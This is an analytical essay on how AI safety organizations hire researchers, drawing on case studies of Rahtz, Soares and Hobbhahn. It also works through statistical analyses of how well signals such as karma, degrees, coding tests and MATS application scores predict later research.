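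Contests also take a lot of the organizers' time. An earlier AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019, and its entries fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the last. The Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* page lists a lack of prestige and the demands on the organizers as the main obstacles. METR has offered a similar but smaller bounty, and told participants that it might consider those who did especially well for a full-time job.

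### What hirers thought of their own rounds

In 2026 the research lead of a new alignment team in London described how he had hired seven researchers at once. He paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal. They had to identify a gap in AI safety research, explain how they would approach it, and say how they would share the results. The team graded the proposals without seeing the applicants' names.

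He found the work test and the references the most informative steps. He thought he would have judged raw research ability about as well from those two alone. The interviews mostly helped him decide whether a person would fit in. But he wrote this when the team had only just started work, so he could not yet check whether the evidence he found persuasive predicted good research.

Neel Nanda, who mentors researchers through MATS, gives his applicants a ten-hour task. Commenting on *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, he called CV screening "super noisy" and said he learned far more from the task. He accepts many people who look mediocre on paper and turns down many who look impressive. Nanda is in a better position than most hirers to judge how useful CVs are, because he supervises people whom others would have rejected based on their CVs. He can't check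 the task in the same way, because people who do badly on it don't join him.

Marius Hobbhahn wrote that essay after seeing the job market from both sides. In late summer 2022, while doing a PhD in machine learning, he thought five or six organizations were worth applying to. He gave himself a 5 to 20% chance at each and about a 50% chance of at least one offer. He reached the final stage several times but received no offers. The 50% estimate was probably too high even if the individual estimates were right, because a weakness that one employer notices is likely to put off the others. In one final interview he could not answer detailed questions about the alignment problem, so he changed his research agenda.

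He then started Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and conducted 70 to 100 interviews in 2023. He was surprised by how much he could learn from them, and thought it was very hard to pass for a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes without being one. He put most weight on finished work close to the job. If two candidates for an interpretability post were otherwise similar, he would find it much easier to judge the one who had completed a three-month interpretability project and published the code.

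Hobbhahn's own experience also supports using public writing to find people. Several people and organizations had asked him to apply for a job or help with a project, almost always citing one of his blog posts as the reason. But none of the employers he applied to in 2022 made him an offer.

He concluded that hiring in AI safety was fairly meritocratic and that the employers who rejected him had been right. His view carries some weight because a rejected candidate has reason to think otherwise. But he also said that he would suspect the employer had made a mistake or the successful candidate had good connections until he learned who had got the job, and then it was immediately obvious to him that the other person was the better fit. Someone who already knows the result can easily find reasons for it. He could not compare how he would have done in those jobs with how the successful candidates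 did.

As an employer, Hobbhahn had the same difficulty. If Apollo's recruits did well, its interviews might have picked out the best applicants, or most of the finalists might have done equally well. He would have been pleased with his choices either way. He described a market with far more good applicants than jobs, and in such a market an employer can be satisfied with almost any sensible procedure.

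### Language models and take-home tests

Applicants can now ask a language model to do much of a take-home test. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) sets different rules for each stage. Candidates should write the first draft of an application themselves and may then use Claude, Anthropic's model, to refine it. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not during take-home assessments or live interviews unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

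An employer can enforce a ban on AI models in a live interview, especially in person, but can hardly do so when the candidate works at home. Suppose 100 people take a test that 30 of them could pass unaided. If one in five of the other 70 secretly uses a model and passes, 44 people pass, and only 30 of them, or 68%, have the ability the test was meant to measure. The 56 who fail because they followed the rules are at a disadvantage for being honest. An employer can identify some of the people who used a model by asking everyone who passes to explain or extend their solution in an interview.

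The alternative is to permit AI tools and test something they do less well. Google DeepMind's safety team did this by allowing coding agents in its engineering interviews. The London team set a research proposal partly because agents now write so much of the code, which leaves the researcher to decide what is worth doing. A model can draft a proposal too, but ARC's 2023 puzzles are probably more vulnerable to AI use, because current models do well on puzzles with definite answers.

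Take-home tests also lose value as they circulate. The London research lead would share his only privately, because if he published it, applicants to another organization that used it could prepare for months. A candidate who gets an old test and its grading scheme can use a language model to practise on many new versions in an afternoon.

Employers use AI tools too. Anthropic has Claude draft job descriptions, develop interview questions and identify people to approach, but does not let it make hiring decisions. Public writing may become useful in a new way when a model helps find candidates, since the model can read everything a candidate has posted on a forum, including posts that received hardly any votes.

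## Individual cases of hiring and rejection

Many people who work in alignment have LessWrong accounts, but that does not show that their writing got them hired, because people who care about alignment tend to write there anyway. A person's career is evidence that writing helped them get hired only if they or their employer have said publicly what part it played.

Few people pass this test. Matthew Rahtz, Nate Soares and Marius Hobbhahn do, and two people who worked part-time for MIRI in 2014 come close. The programmer MIRI rejected after a workshop in 2019 does not, because he published his account only after the rejection. Peter Hase does not either, because the Alignment Forum's moderators refused him membership of the forum, not a job.

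### Matthew Rahtz's eight months of debugging

In 2022, Rohin Shah cited a blog post by Matthew Rahtz as an example of one that would earn its author an interview at DeepMind. Shah had come across the post while reviewing applicants for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He said it was easily good enough for an interview there and was most of what was needed for an offer.

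In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a post on his own blog, Rahtz (2018) described a side project in which he rebuilt a system that OpenAI and DeepMind had published the year before. The system trains an agent from human feedback. A person compares pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network called the reward predictor learns from many of these comparisons which behaviour people prefer. The agent then learns behaviour that the predictor rates highly.

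Most of the post is about what went wrong. His first version ran but the agent failed to learn, and he spent a couple of months finding out why. The cause was a mistake in normalization, the rescaling of numbers to a standard range, which affected both the rewards and the pixel data. The reward predictor's accuracy had looked fine throughout. When he gave the agent the difference between successive video frames, it did much better than he could explain in such a simple environment. He was tempted to keep the improvement and move on, but he worked out that subtracting frames had set the background to zero, which pointed to the normalization.

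He also described changing how he worked. A training run could take 10 hours, so trying the first idea that came to mind could waste a day. He began spending up to an hour, and sometimes several days, thinking of possible causes before starting another run. He kept a work log in four parts: what he was trying to produce, his current hypotheses, the runs in progress and what he wanted to learn from each, and the results.

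Near the end, Rahtz reran three copies of a job that had worked before, and only one succeeded. If that was the true success rate, someone who tried each version of the program once would discard a correct version two times in three. Rahtz concluded that he had to repeat every run with different random seeds, a habit that Adam Gleave thought people without a PhD often lacked.

Rahtz spent about eight months of his spare time on the project. He had planned for three, which he had thought was a pessimistic estimate. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. He used 442 GPU hours and far more CPU hours, and paid about $850 for cloud computing. He also had free use of his university's cluster, so he was not working entirely outside academia.

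Shah could have learned from a high vote count that many readers liked the post, but not how Rahtz behaved when he was stuck, which employers usually learn only from a trial. A post that presented only the finished agent might have received just as many votes and been much less informative. Readers could also check some of the account, because Rahtz linked to example runs on a service that saved each run's code, command and output.

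Rahtz thought his engineering had improved a lot, but he admitted that he had wanted to get better at research and had seen little progress there. He suspected that he would have learned more about choosing ideas by reading influential papers and writing summaries and critiques of them. Someone who only wanted to impress employers would probably have left this out, so the admission makes the rest of the post more believable. It also fits the distinction that the laboratories draw between engineering and research, because Rahtz had shown that he could make a difficult system work, but on a problem that other people had chosen.

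Shah's judgement is strong evidence that a blog post can be enough for an interview, because he was assessing applicants when he made it. His remark about DeepMind is weaker evidence because it was hypothetical. He recalled the post about four years after Rahtz wrote it, when someone asked what made a self-taught engineer worth interviewing. He could not describe a general standard, so he gave an example that easily met it. A much less impressive post might also have been enough. He did not say whether Rahtz got the internship.

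The case also suggests that a forum portfolio can take much longer to produce than the time spent writing it. Rahtz could probably have written the post in a few days, but he first needed eight months of work to have something to report.

### Nate Soares and the December workshop

Nate Soares is the best-known example of someone who went from LessWrong to a research job at MIRI. He had bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics and was working as a software engineer at Google. He had taken only two mathematics courses outside the computer science department at university, though he had been two years ahead of his classmates in mathematics at school.

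Soares found LessWrong while doing research for his own website about clear thinking. In his January 2014 essay *On saving the world*, he wrote that he had come to agree with MIRI by July 2013. He also described nine years of trying to improve the world with a "complete failure to network", so he probably knew nobody at MIRI when he began.

*The mechanics of my recent productivity*, also from January 2014, describes what followed. Between 11 August and 12 December 2013 he studied for just under 500 hours while keeping his job at Google, mostly at 30 to 40 hours a week. He read seven textbooks, finishing five, and summarized two of MIRI's research papers. He posted reviews on LessWrong of books from MIRI's list of recommended courses, usually drafting each one on the Sunday after he finished the book. He had also begun donating to MIRI.

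Soares's series of reviews showed readers how quickly he was learning and that he kept going, which a single good post could not have shown. One reader later described following his training with growing excitement over several months. Such evidence matters to an employer filling a full-time job. In a 2019 discussion of MIRI's hiring, one participant thought that quite a few people could produce relevant work occasionally, but very few could do it often enough to justify a salary.

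MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of a week-long workshop in December 2013 and told him he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed, and helped Benja Fallenstein discover a result about tiling agents, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. About three weeks later MIRI made him a research associate, an unpaid position he could hold alongside his job at Google. He became a full-time researcher on 1 April 2014.

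Soares's popular series on productivity, which includes both essays, came out in January 2014, after the workshop. Of his LessWrong posts, only the book reviews, the paper summaries and a post about learning difficult material could have influenced the invitation. Soares wrote that he had successfully signalled his competence and drive "to the right people" and that this had played a part. He did not say who they were or whether he had reached them through the reviews, his donations or private conversation.

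When MIRI (2014) announced the appointment in March, it explained that it had chosen Soares because he had worked through much of the course list in time for the workshop and had shown there that he could contribute to the research in several ways, "including writing". That phrase refers to what he did at the workshop, not to his LessWrong posts.

MIRI badly needed clear writing. According to its *2013 in Review*, perhaps the most common complaint from the leading researchers it approached was that its work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. A paper on tiling agents had taken about two months of its researchers' time. The December workshop led to seven technical reports, so a participant who could write up results well was immediately useful.

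In his first year, Soares wrote or co-wrote a dozen papers, six of them for MIRI's technical agenda, and compiled its research guide. He counted himself as primary author of nine in an update to his 2014 post, but of half in *Taking the reins at MIRI*, which he published in 2015 as he became MIRI's executive director, 18 months after his first workshop.

The reviews therefore probably helped him get a place at the workshop, and his work there in person with MIRI's researchers decided the offer. The two-day invitation also suggests that MIRI had seen enough to be interested but wanted to watch him work before committing to even a full week.

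Between June and December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend future workshops. By the end of the year, it had yet to process 47 of them and considered 60 of the applicants promising. Of those 60, 23 had already attended a workshop. MIRI had had little or no earlier contact with about half of the 23, so applicants did not need to know its staff to get in.

Thirty-five researchers, 15 of them with PhDs, took part in that year's five workshops. MIRI expected to hire two of the 35 (about 6%), presumably Soares and Fallenstein. The 227 applications can't be used to calculate a hiring rate, because the first workshop took place before the application page opened and some participants came by other routes.

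Five years later, a LessWrong user asked in *Is it harder to become a MIRI mathematician in 2019* whether the same route still existed. The user found no mathematicians among MIRI's hires since mid-2017. MIRI was also publishing less of its work and holding fewer workshops, so someone who repeated Soares's 18 weeks of study might have had nowhere to show the result. The user had chosen Soares because his blogging made his case the easiest to follow, but warned that he might be unusually good at studying. One person who replied had a similar background and had read Soares's story in 2018. After watching MIRI for a year, they concluded that it had no room for more mathematicians for the time being and decided to take a mathematics degree.

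### Two writers MIRI already knew

MIRI's March 2014 announcement also named Robby Bensinger and Katja Grace, both in part-time roles. Neither case fully meets the test for inclusion because MIRI described their writing without saying how much it influenced its decision to hire them.

Bensinger's job was to describe open problems in MIRI's research. After the tiling agents paper had taken so long, MIRI looked for a method that would use less of its researchers' time. Yudkowsky wrote a rough description in a Facebook group of the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that physically contains it, and Bensinger worked with several other people to turn this into clear posts for LessWrong. The first post appeared in December 2013, and three months later Bensinger was still explaining the same problem for MIRI. He may already have been on the payroll when he wrote the first post, so it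 could have been part of his job rather than a reason for hiring him.

Grace began working on questions about forecasting. She had already written a report for MIRI on how quickly algorithms had improved in six fields, which was a good sample of this work.

For Fallenstein, the fourth person in the announcement, MIRI listed four workshops and several new results but no writing. In the three cases where MIRI did mention writing, the person had done it for MIRI or at one of its workshops, which makes it closer to a work trial than to a post by a stranger.

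### Marius Hobbhahn's rejections

Hobbhahn's blog posts had brought him several invitations, but his own applications in 2022 led to no offers.

Details he added in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* help explain the difference. He applied for research scientist posts, which usually involved an interview about past research. His plans for alignment research had nothing to do with his thesis, so he had to persuade interviewers that he could succeed in a new area. He had expected this to be easier, because people in the field often said it needed more researchers.

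Hobbhahn could also choose to write about subjects he had thought through, but an interviewer could ask about any part of the alignment problem. In one final interview, the questions exposed parts he had not yet worked out. He did not say whether the employers who rejected him had read his posts.

He had decided before applying that he would do independent research if every application failed. He had also chosen to work on detecting deception in AI models, and would have funded the work with a grant or his own money. He started Apollo Research because nobody else was working on exactly the problem he thought most important.

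### How far the writing took each candidate

| Candidate | Public or commissioned writing | Being found | Getting an interview or workshop place | Getting an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahtz | Blog post about rebuilding a published system | Apparently already an applicant | Sufficient, in Shah's judgement | Most of the way, in Shah's judgement |
| Soares | Book reviews and paper summaries | Possible | Probably helped | MIRI cited his work at the workshop |
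| Bensinger | LessWrong post written with MIRI | Already known to MIRI | Unknown | Same kind of work as the job |
| Grace | Report for MIRI | Already known to MIRI | Unknown | Same kind of work as the job |
| Hobbhahn | Blog posts | Yes, several times | Reached final rounds, but the effect of the posts is unknown | No offers in 2022 |

No employer in these cases said it had made an offer because of a post alone. Rahtz's case came closest, and his post was about the kind of engineering a research group would want him to do. Even a very good general essay on AI risk would have left Shah with much more to find out in an interview.

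Neither the candidates nor the employers mentioned karma when they explained these decisions. Karma would have been a poor guide in Soares's case. His posts on how to study hard appealed to far more people than a review of a logic textbook could, but the review was better evidence that he could do MIRI's mathematics.

The cases are also old. Soares joined MIRI in 2014, and Rahtz and Hobbhahn did the writing described here before language models could do much of the work behind a technical post. A frontier laboratory's hiring decision since 2024, explained by the people who made it, would be a better guide for current applicants than any of these cases.

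### Why the published cases are mostly successes

People have more reason to describe a successful route into research than an unsuccessful one. Soares wrote partly to encourage others to follow him and to show them how much effort it would take. MIRI announced its hires but did not name the people it rejected. Shah was answering a question about what would be good enough, so he chose a post that met that standard.

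A rejected candidate may want to apply to the same few organizations again, and so may prefer not to criticize them in public. Someone who wrote for two years, heard from nobody and went back to ordinary software work has little to gain from telling the story, and few people in alignment would notice it. Hobbhahn published his account of rejection after he had founded his own organization, when he had less to lose than someone still looking for a job.

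A success rate can't be calculated from published stories without knowing what share of successful and unsuccessful applicants publish them. Suppose 200 people write serious technical posts and then apply for alignment jobs, and 5 of those who get jobs and 4 of those who don't describe what happened. The published stories will show a success rate of 56% whether 10 or 40 of the 200 people got jobs. The true rate is 5% in the first case and 20% in the second.

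More stories would solve the problem only if people who failed became as likely to tell theirs as people who succeeded. An employer could do better by recording, for every applicant, whether they had written in public, whether anyone read that writing before deciding on an interview, and what happened next. MIRI's count of workshop applications shows that even a very small organization can keep such records, although its published figures do not separate applicants who had written in public from those who had not.

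Even a success rate would not show how much the writing helped, because people who write good technical posts can often impress employers in other ways. Soares might have done just as well at the workshop after 500 hours of private study, but without the reviews MIRI would have had less reason to invite him. He did not say what else MIRI's staff knew about him when they invited him.

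## How well the signals predicted later research

To find out whether karma or a degree predicts good research, an employer would have to record both for every applicant before deciding whom to hire. Some years later, it would have to find out what research all the applicants had produced, including those it rejected. Someone who didn't know the applicants' karma or degrees would then have to judge that research without relying on its popularity on a forum.

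Karma is easier to test than most signals, because the forums keep the posts of people who never found a job in alignment. A researcher could list everyone who posted about alignment in 2020 and look up what each published later. But the list would not show who had applied for a job, and the scores on those posts now include any votes readers cast after an author became well known.

Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from several media for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), sorted the texts into topics by computer and counted them. According to their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the number of articles on the Alignment Forum grew rapidly, and a few researchers wrote many articles while most wrote few. Because these figures cover only how much people wrote and on what subjects, they cannot show whether the prolific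 writers were better researchers, or whether early karma would have identified them.

The closest evidence comes from MATS, which has compared its fellows' education, coding tests, publication records and references when they applied with how they did afterwards. It did not look at karma or Alignment Forum membership, so its data can be used to test only the alternatives to forum writing. Even that test is imperfect, because mentors could rate only the people MATS admitted.

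### How selection hides a good signal

Employers can usually compare scores with performance only for the people they hired, who tend to have similar scores. This range restriction makes the correlation between score and performance smaller among hires than among all applicants.

Suppose that scores and later performance correlate at *R* = 0.50 among applicants, and put both on a scale where the variance is 1. The score then accounts for *R*² = 0.25 of the variance in performance, and everything else accounts for 0.75. Now suppose that the scores of the people hired have half the spread, so that *u*, the ratio of the two standard deviations, is 0.5. The variance that comes from the score falls to 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625. The other 0.75 stays the same, because the employer did not select on it. Among the hires, the score accounts for 0.0625 out of 0.8125, or 7.7%, and the correlation is the square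 root of that, 0.28. In general,

*r* = *uR* / √(1 − *R*² + *u*²*R*²).

The next table shows the results if scores follow a bell curve and the employer takes the highest-scoring applicants. The last row uses MATS's approximate selection rate for summer 2026, when it made offers to about 120 of 2,200 applicants.

| Share of applicants hired | *u* | 0.50 among applicants becomes | 0.30 among applicants becomes |
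|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top quarter | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Top 5.5% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

With 60 hires, an observed correlation of 0.21 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.44, so an employer who saw this result could easily drop a very good signal.

Employers weigh several qualities together, which can further distort comparisons among the people they hire. For example, an employer might hire everyone who is strong in programming, research or both, from a pool where half the applicants are strong programmers, half are strong researchers, and the two skills are unrelated. Every weak programmer hired would be a strong researcher, but only half of the strong programmers would be. Among the hires, programming skill would therefore be associated with worse research, even though the two were unrelated among applicants.

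An employer can avoid both problems by admitting some people regardless of their scores. The organizers of a Yale fellowship on effective altruism came close to doing this. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive* found no evidence that two years of interview scores predicted how engaged fellows later became. A reader pointed out that the correlation covered only the people the organizers had selected, and suggested following up everyone who had applied. That autumn the organizers admitted everyone they interviewed, so they could later check the scores across the whole group. Another effective altruism fellowship, which rejected about 60% of its applicants, found that its total application score did predict fellows' overall performance. Neither fellowship measured research, but both had the same difficulty as an alignment employer.

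### MATS's checks on its own choices

MATS (2026) is a set of 31 analyses of how the MATS fellowship chose its fellows, dated 10 May and intended to guide the autumn selection. It reads like an internal working document. It is unsigned and appears outside MATS's website, so the attribution to MATS is based on its contents. Some of its summaries contradict its tables, but it is unusually detailed, and many of its results are unflattering to MATS.

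One result may reflect range restriction. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to grade applications and combined the grades into a composite score. Each research group in the programme later ranked the applicants it wanted. If we pair each applicant ranked by at least one group with each applicant ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score in 82% of pairs across the whole pool. (This percentage is the AUC, and chance would give 50%.) Among applicants who reached the final stage, it was 68%. The first figure is partly circular because MATS used the composite score to decide who reached the final stage, and only those applicants could be ranked. Both figures also measure how well the score predicted MATS's decisions, which it could do without predicting good research.

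MATS measured performance by the ratings that mentors gave fellows during the programme. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports R², the share of the variation in these ratings that the application data could account for. The data were a coding score, level of education and three counts of skills and experience. For the two later cohorts, MATS added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

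R² rises with every feature added, even a meaningless one. With *p* meaningless features and *n* people, it averages *p*/(*n* − 1). The last column below shows R² after the usual correction for this.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features | R² | R² expected from chance | Corrected R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

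In cohort 7, education, coding scores and skill counts together predicted ratings no better than chance. MATS found that no feature, including education, was consistently a strong predictor across all three cohorts, so fellows with higher degrees did not reliably get better ratings. This is the most direct evidence on degrees in these analyses, but it covers only people MATS had already admitted. Those without a higher degree had presumably shown something else to make up for it.

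The reviewers' scores explain most of the improvement in the later cohorts. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compared these four scores with the three counts, which a language model had produced by sorting each item on a résumé as familiar, applied or expert. The reviewers' scores had an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8 and 0.18 in cohort 9, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for the counts. After the correction for chance, the reviewers' scores account for about 12% of the variation in both cohorts and the counts for about 1%. MATS warned that the comparison was unfair to its newer system, which does more with a résumé than count items.

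MATS concluded from its low R² values that selection from applications is fundamentally noisy. Predictions for any one applicant are noisy, but an R² of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which is useful to an employer with many applicants. If that correlation held across the whole pool, the top 5.5% by score would perform, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations above the average applicant.

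### Coding tests, references and publications

The best-known result within MATS concerns CodeSignal, a commercial programming test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that, across three cohorts, successful applicants had outscored unsuccessful ones in 70 to 78% of pairs. But among the fellows, the rank correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

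The data do not fully justify that advice. In cohort 8, coding scores correlated at −0.33 both with mentors' ratings of fellows' knowledge of AI safety and with their ratings of fellows' commitment to the mission. A plausible explanation is that weak programmers got in only if they were impressive in these other ways, as in the example of the two kinds of strength, since learning to program is unlikely to make anyone less committed. If MATS dropped the test, it might admit people who program worse than any fellow in these data, and the correlations cannot show how those people would do. The correlations do suggest that an employer choosing between finalists should not prefer the one with the higher coding score.

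MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* partly tests the hirers' belief that a trusted colleague's endorsement is the best evidence. In cohort 9, the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. The 40 fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. The direction of this difference fits what hirers told MATS about ordinary academic references. But once MATS accounted for the four reviewers' scores, having a referee from a safety organization added nothing to the prediction. MATS classified referees only by where they worked, so it could not test the more important question of whether the reader knew and trusted the referee.

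Of these analyses, MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* comes closest to testing whether the signals predicted later research. It used much the same features to predict which fellows would later publish, and got AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. MATS acknowledged that these were probably too high, because it had built and tested each model on the same people.

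A rough calculation suggests that chance could account for nearly all of this. In cohort 9, 13 of 87 fellows had published. Nine meaningless features would then produce an AUC of about 0.75, and MATS got 0.753. In cohort 7, 18 of 26 fellows had published. Five meaningless features would produce about 0.77, and MATS got 0.757. The reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed more than any other feature in the two cohorts that had such a score. These models are weak evidence that people who have published will publish again, though that is plausible.

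The samples also leave out many of the most productive fellows. MATS counts its extension phase, in which some fellows continue their research, as a separate cohort, and it assigned each person to their latest cohort. The model for cohort 8 therefore covers the 21 fellows who stopped after the main programme and excludes the 75 who continued.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a research group in the MATS programme and set applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, which they had designed independently of MATS. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a rank correlation of 0.05 between MATS's composite and the task scores of the 87 people who completed it, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. The result is disappointing for MATS, but it doesn't show that the composite is useless, because all 87 had already passed MATS's earlier stages. If this had halved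 the spread of their composite scores, the top of the interval would correspond to a correlation of about 0.47 among all applicants.

Two other measures have so far been compared only with MATS's choices. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted the kinds of AI safety activity each applicant reported, such as courses and research programmes. The count barely predicted whether a research group would want the person, with an AUC of 0.53. MATS thought this was because a serious project and a superficial course count equally. Total karma has a similar weakness.

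The other measure was a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. Groups ranked 47% of the people who exceeded expectations and 12% of those who fell below them, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. The 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 average of those who exceeded expectations, so without the flag an employer would have mistaken them for the strongest candidates.

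### What counts as good research

Every correlation with performance depends on how well performance was measured. MATS said in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* that defining good alignment research was "very complicated" and deserved its own post.

MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four ratings. MATS called this a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives high marks for everything. Some fellows may really be better at all four, but an employer can't use these ratings to learn whether a signal predicts research execution in particular.

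Mentors are also not neutral judges, because they often rate fellows they chose themselves. *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose scholars.

Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers' grades for these plans correlate weakly with mentors' ratings. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. The grades' correlations with whether the fellow later published were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04. Reviewers may have been grading something different, such as whether a plan would reduce risk if it succeeded. But the grades and the mentors' ratings can't both be close measures of research ability, and nobody has established which one is, if either.

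Measurement error, like range restriction, shrinks a correlation. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the signal and 0.5 for the mentor's rating, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.32. If selection also halves the spread of scores, it falls to 0.16.

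Averages may also hide the few researchers who have the most impact. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* says that the programme's impact was hard to evaluate until 3 to 12 months afterwards, but that the top one to five scholars were plausibly responsible for most of it. If so, a signal that identified one exceptional researcher in each cohort would be extremely valuable even if it ranked everyone else badly, though its correlation with ratings on a ten-point scale might be close to zero.

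Forum writing is also hard to assess as a signal because the same readers can judge both the writing and the later research. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents regarded the Alignment Forum as their main outlet for research. If their later success were measured by karma or by comments from forum users, early karma would predict it even if it did not reflect the quality of the research, because readers vote for familiar names and for writers who share their assumptions, and both advantages last. If an author's standing with readers accounted for half of the variation in karma at both times, and research quality for none of it, early and late karma would still correlate at 0.5.

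Counting publications doesn't necessarily solve this. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reported that 75% of scholars had published results "in some form", which included LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts as well as papers and code. By that measure, an applicant who already posts regularly will probably succeed, whatever the quality of the posts. Counting only conference papers is more independent, since the referees don't usually come from the forums, but it undervalues theoretical work that has no natural conference. Specialists could instead grade a sample of each person's later work with the names and scores removed. That would cost about as much as grading a work test, but an employer would have to wait several years to do it.

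### Whether being chosen makes people more productive

Fellows do well after MATS. In the same retrospective, 57% of the scholars who had published, or about 43% of all 36 scholars, had work accepted at a conference. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some work related to it. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round of interviews. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* followed more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but it included only those who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and its classification of jobs as AI safety work was partly a matter of judgement.

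These figures show that fellowships are a common route into the field, but not that the programmes picked the right people, because they include no comparison with similar applicants who were rejected. Fellows and new hires get a salary, a mentor, computing power and colleagues. If these raise a person's output, any signal that influences selection will appear to predict output. Suppose an employer hires every applicant with a PhD and rejects the rest, and everyone it hires writes four papers while everyone it rejects writes one in their spare time. The PhD would seem to predict output perfectly even if the two groups were equally able.

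MATS's publication counts have this ambiguity. Fellows who continued into the extension phase were more likely to publish than those who did not.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

The difference could be entirely because MATS kept the better researchers, or entirely because several more months of supported work let ordinary ones finish a paper.

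Economists have tried to separate the effects of training and selection in medicine by comparing physicians who trained in research at the US National Institutes of Health with similar applicants who passed the first screen but were not selected. The trainees were twice as likely to take a research-focused position afterwards, and they had far more publications, citations and grants over their careers. The economists could match the groups only on observable characteristics, so the selectors may have noticed promise that was not in the records. Even so, a difference this large suggests that training accounts for a good part of what looks like accurate selection.

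MATS's alumni also think the programme changed their prospects. In its 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Only the improved skills make someone a better researcher. The other benefits help them get the next job, where they will again have colleagues and computing resources, so an early acceptance could lead to a successful career even if it was partly luck. The respondents chose to take part in the survey and were probably more successful than most alumni.

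MATS could learn more by tracking the later work of applicants it nearly accepted. It put about 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026. Those who never got a place should be similar in ability to the fellows who were narrowly admitted, so a large difference between the two groups' later work would mostly reflect the programme. Comparing people within each group would give better evidence of which application scores predict research.

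### Evidence from other occupations

Psychologists have much larger samples from ordinary jobs. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) combined 85 years of research on how well selection methods predict job performance, and employers treated their figures as standard for two decades. Sackett and colleagues (2022) revised many of those figures downwards.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
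|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by a fixed scheme. Schmidt and Hunter also gave 0.44 for a job tryout, the closest equivalent of a work trial, and 0.10 for years of education. The education figure is a poor guide to the value of a PhD in machine learning because it covers years of schooling of any kind.

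The figures fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues objected to how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. In many of the original studies, an employer had tested its existing staff and compared their scores with their current performance. The employer had not used the test to hire them, so their scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores. But earlier researchers corrected these studies as if the restriction were severe, using estimates from studies in which employers had selected people by their scores.

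Under the correction formula, an observed correlation of 0.28 among staff implies 0.50 among applicants if the staff's scores have half the applicants' spread, but only 0.31 if they have nine-tenths of it. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommended correcting only when there is good evidence of how much the spread was restricted. Their lower estimate for work samples also reflects a newer and larger collection of studies.

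An alignment employer has to decide how far these averages apply to research. A participant in Redwood's public question session in 2021 said better evidence on this would help with hiring. The participant did not know whether intelligence, work samples, structured interviews and résumé screening correlate more or less strongly with research productivity than with job performance in general, and expected similar questions about programming.

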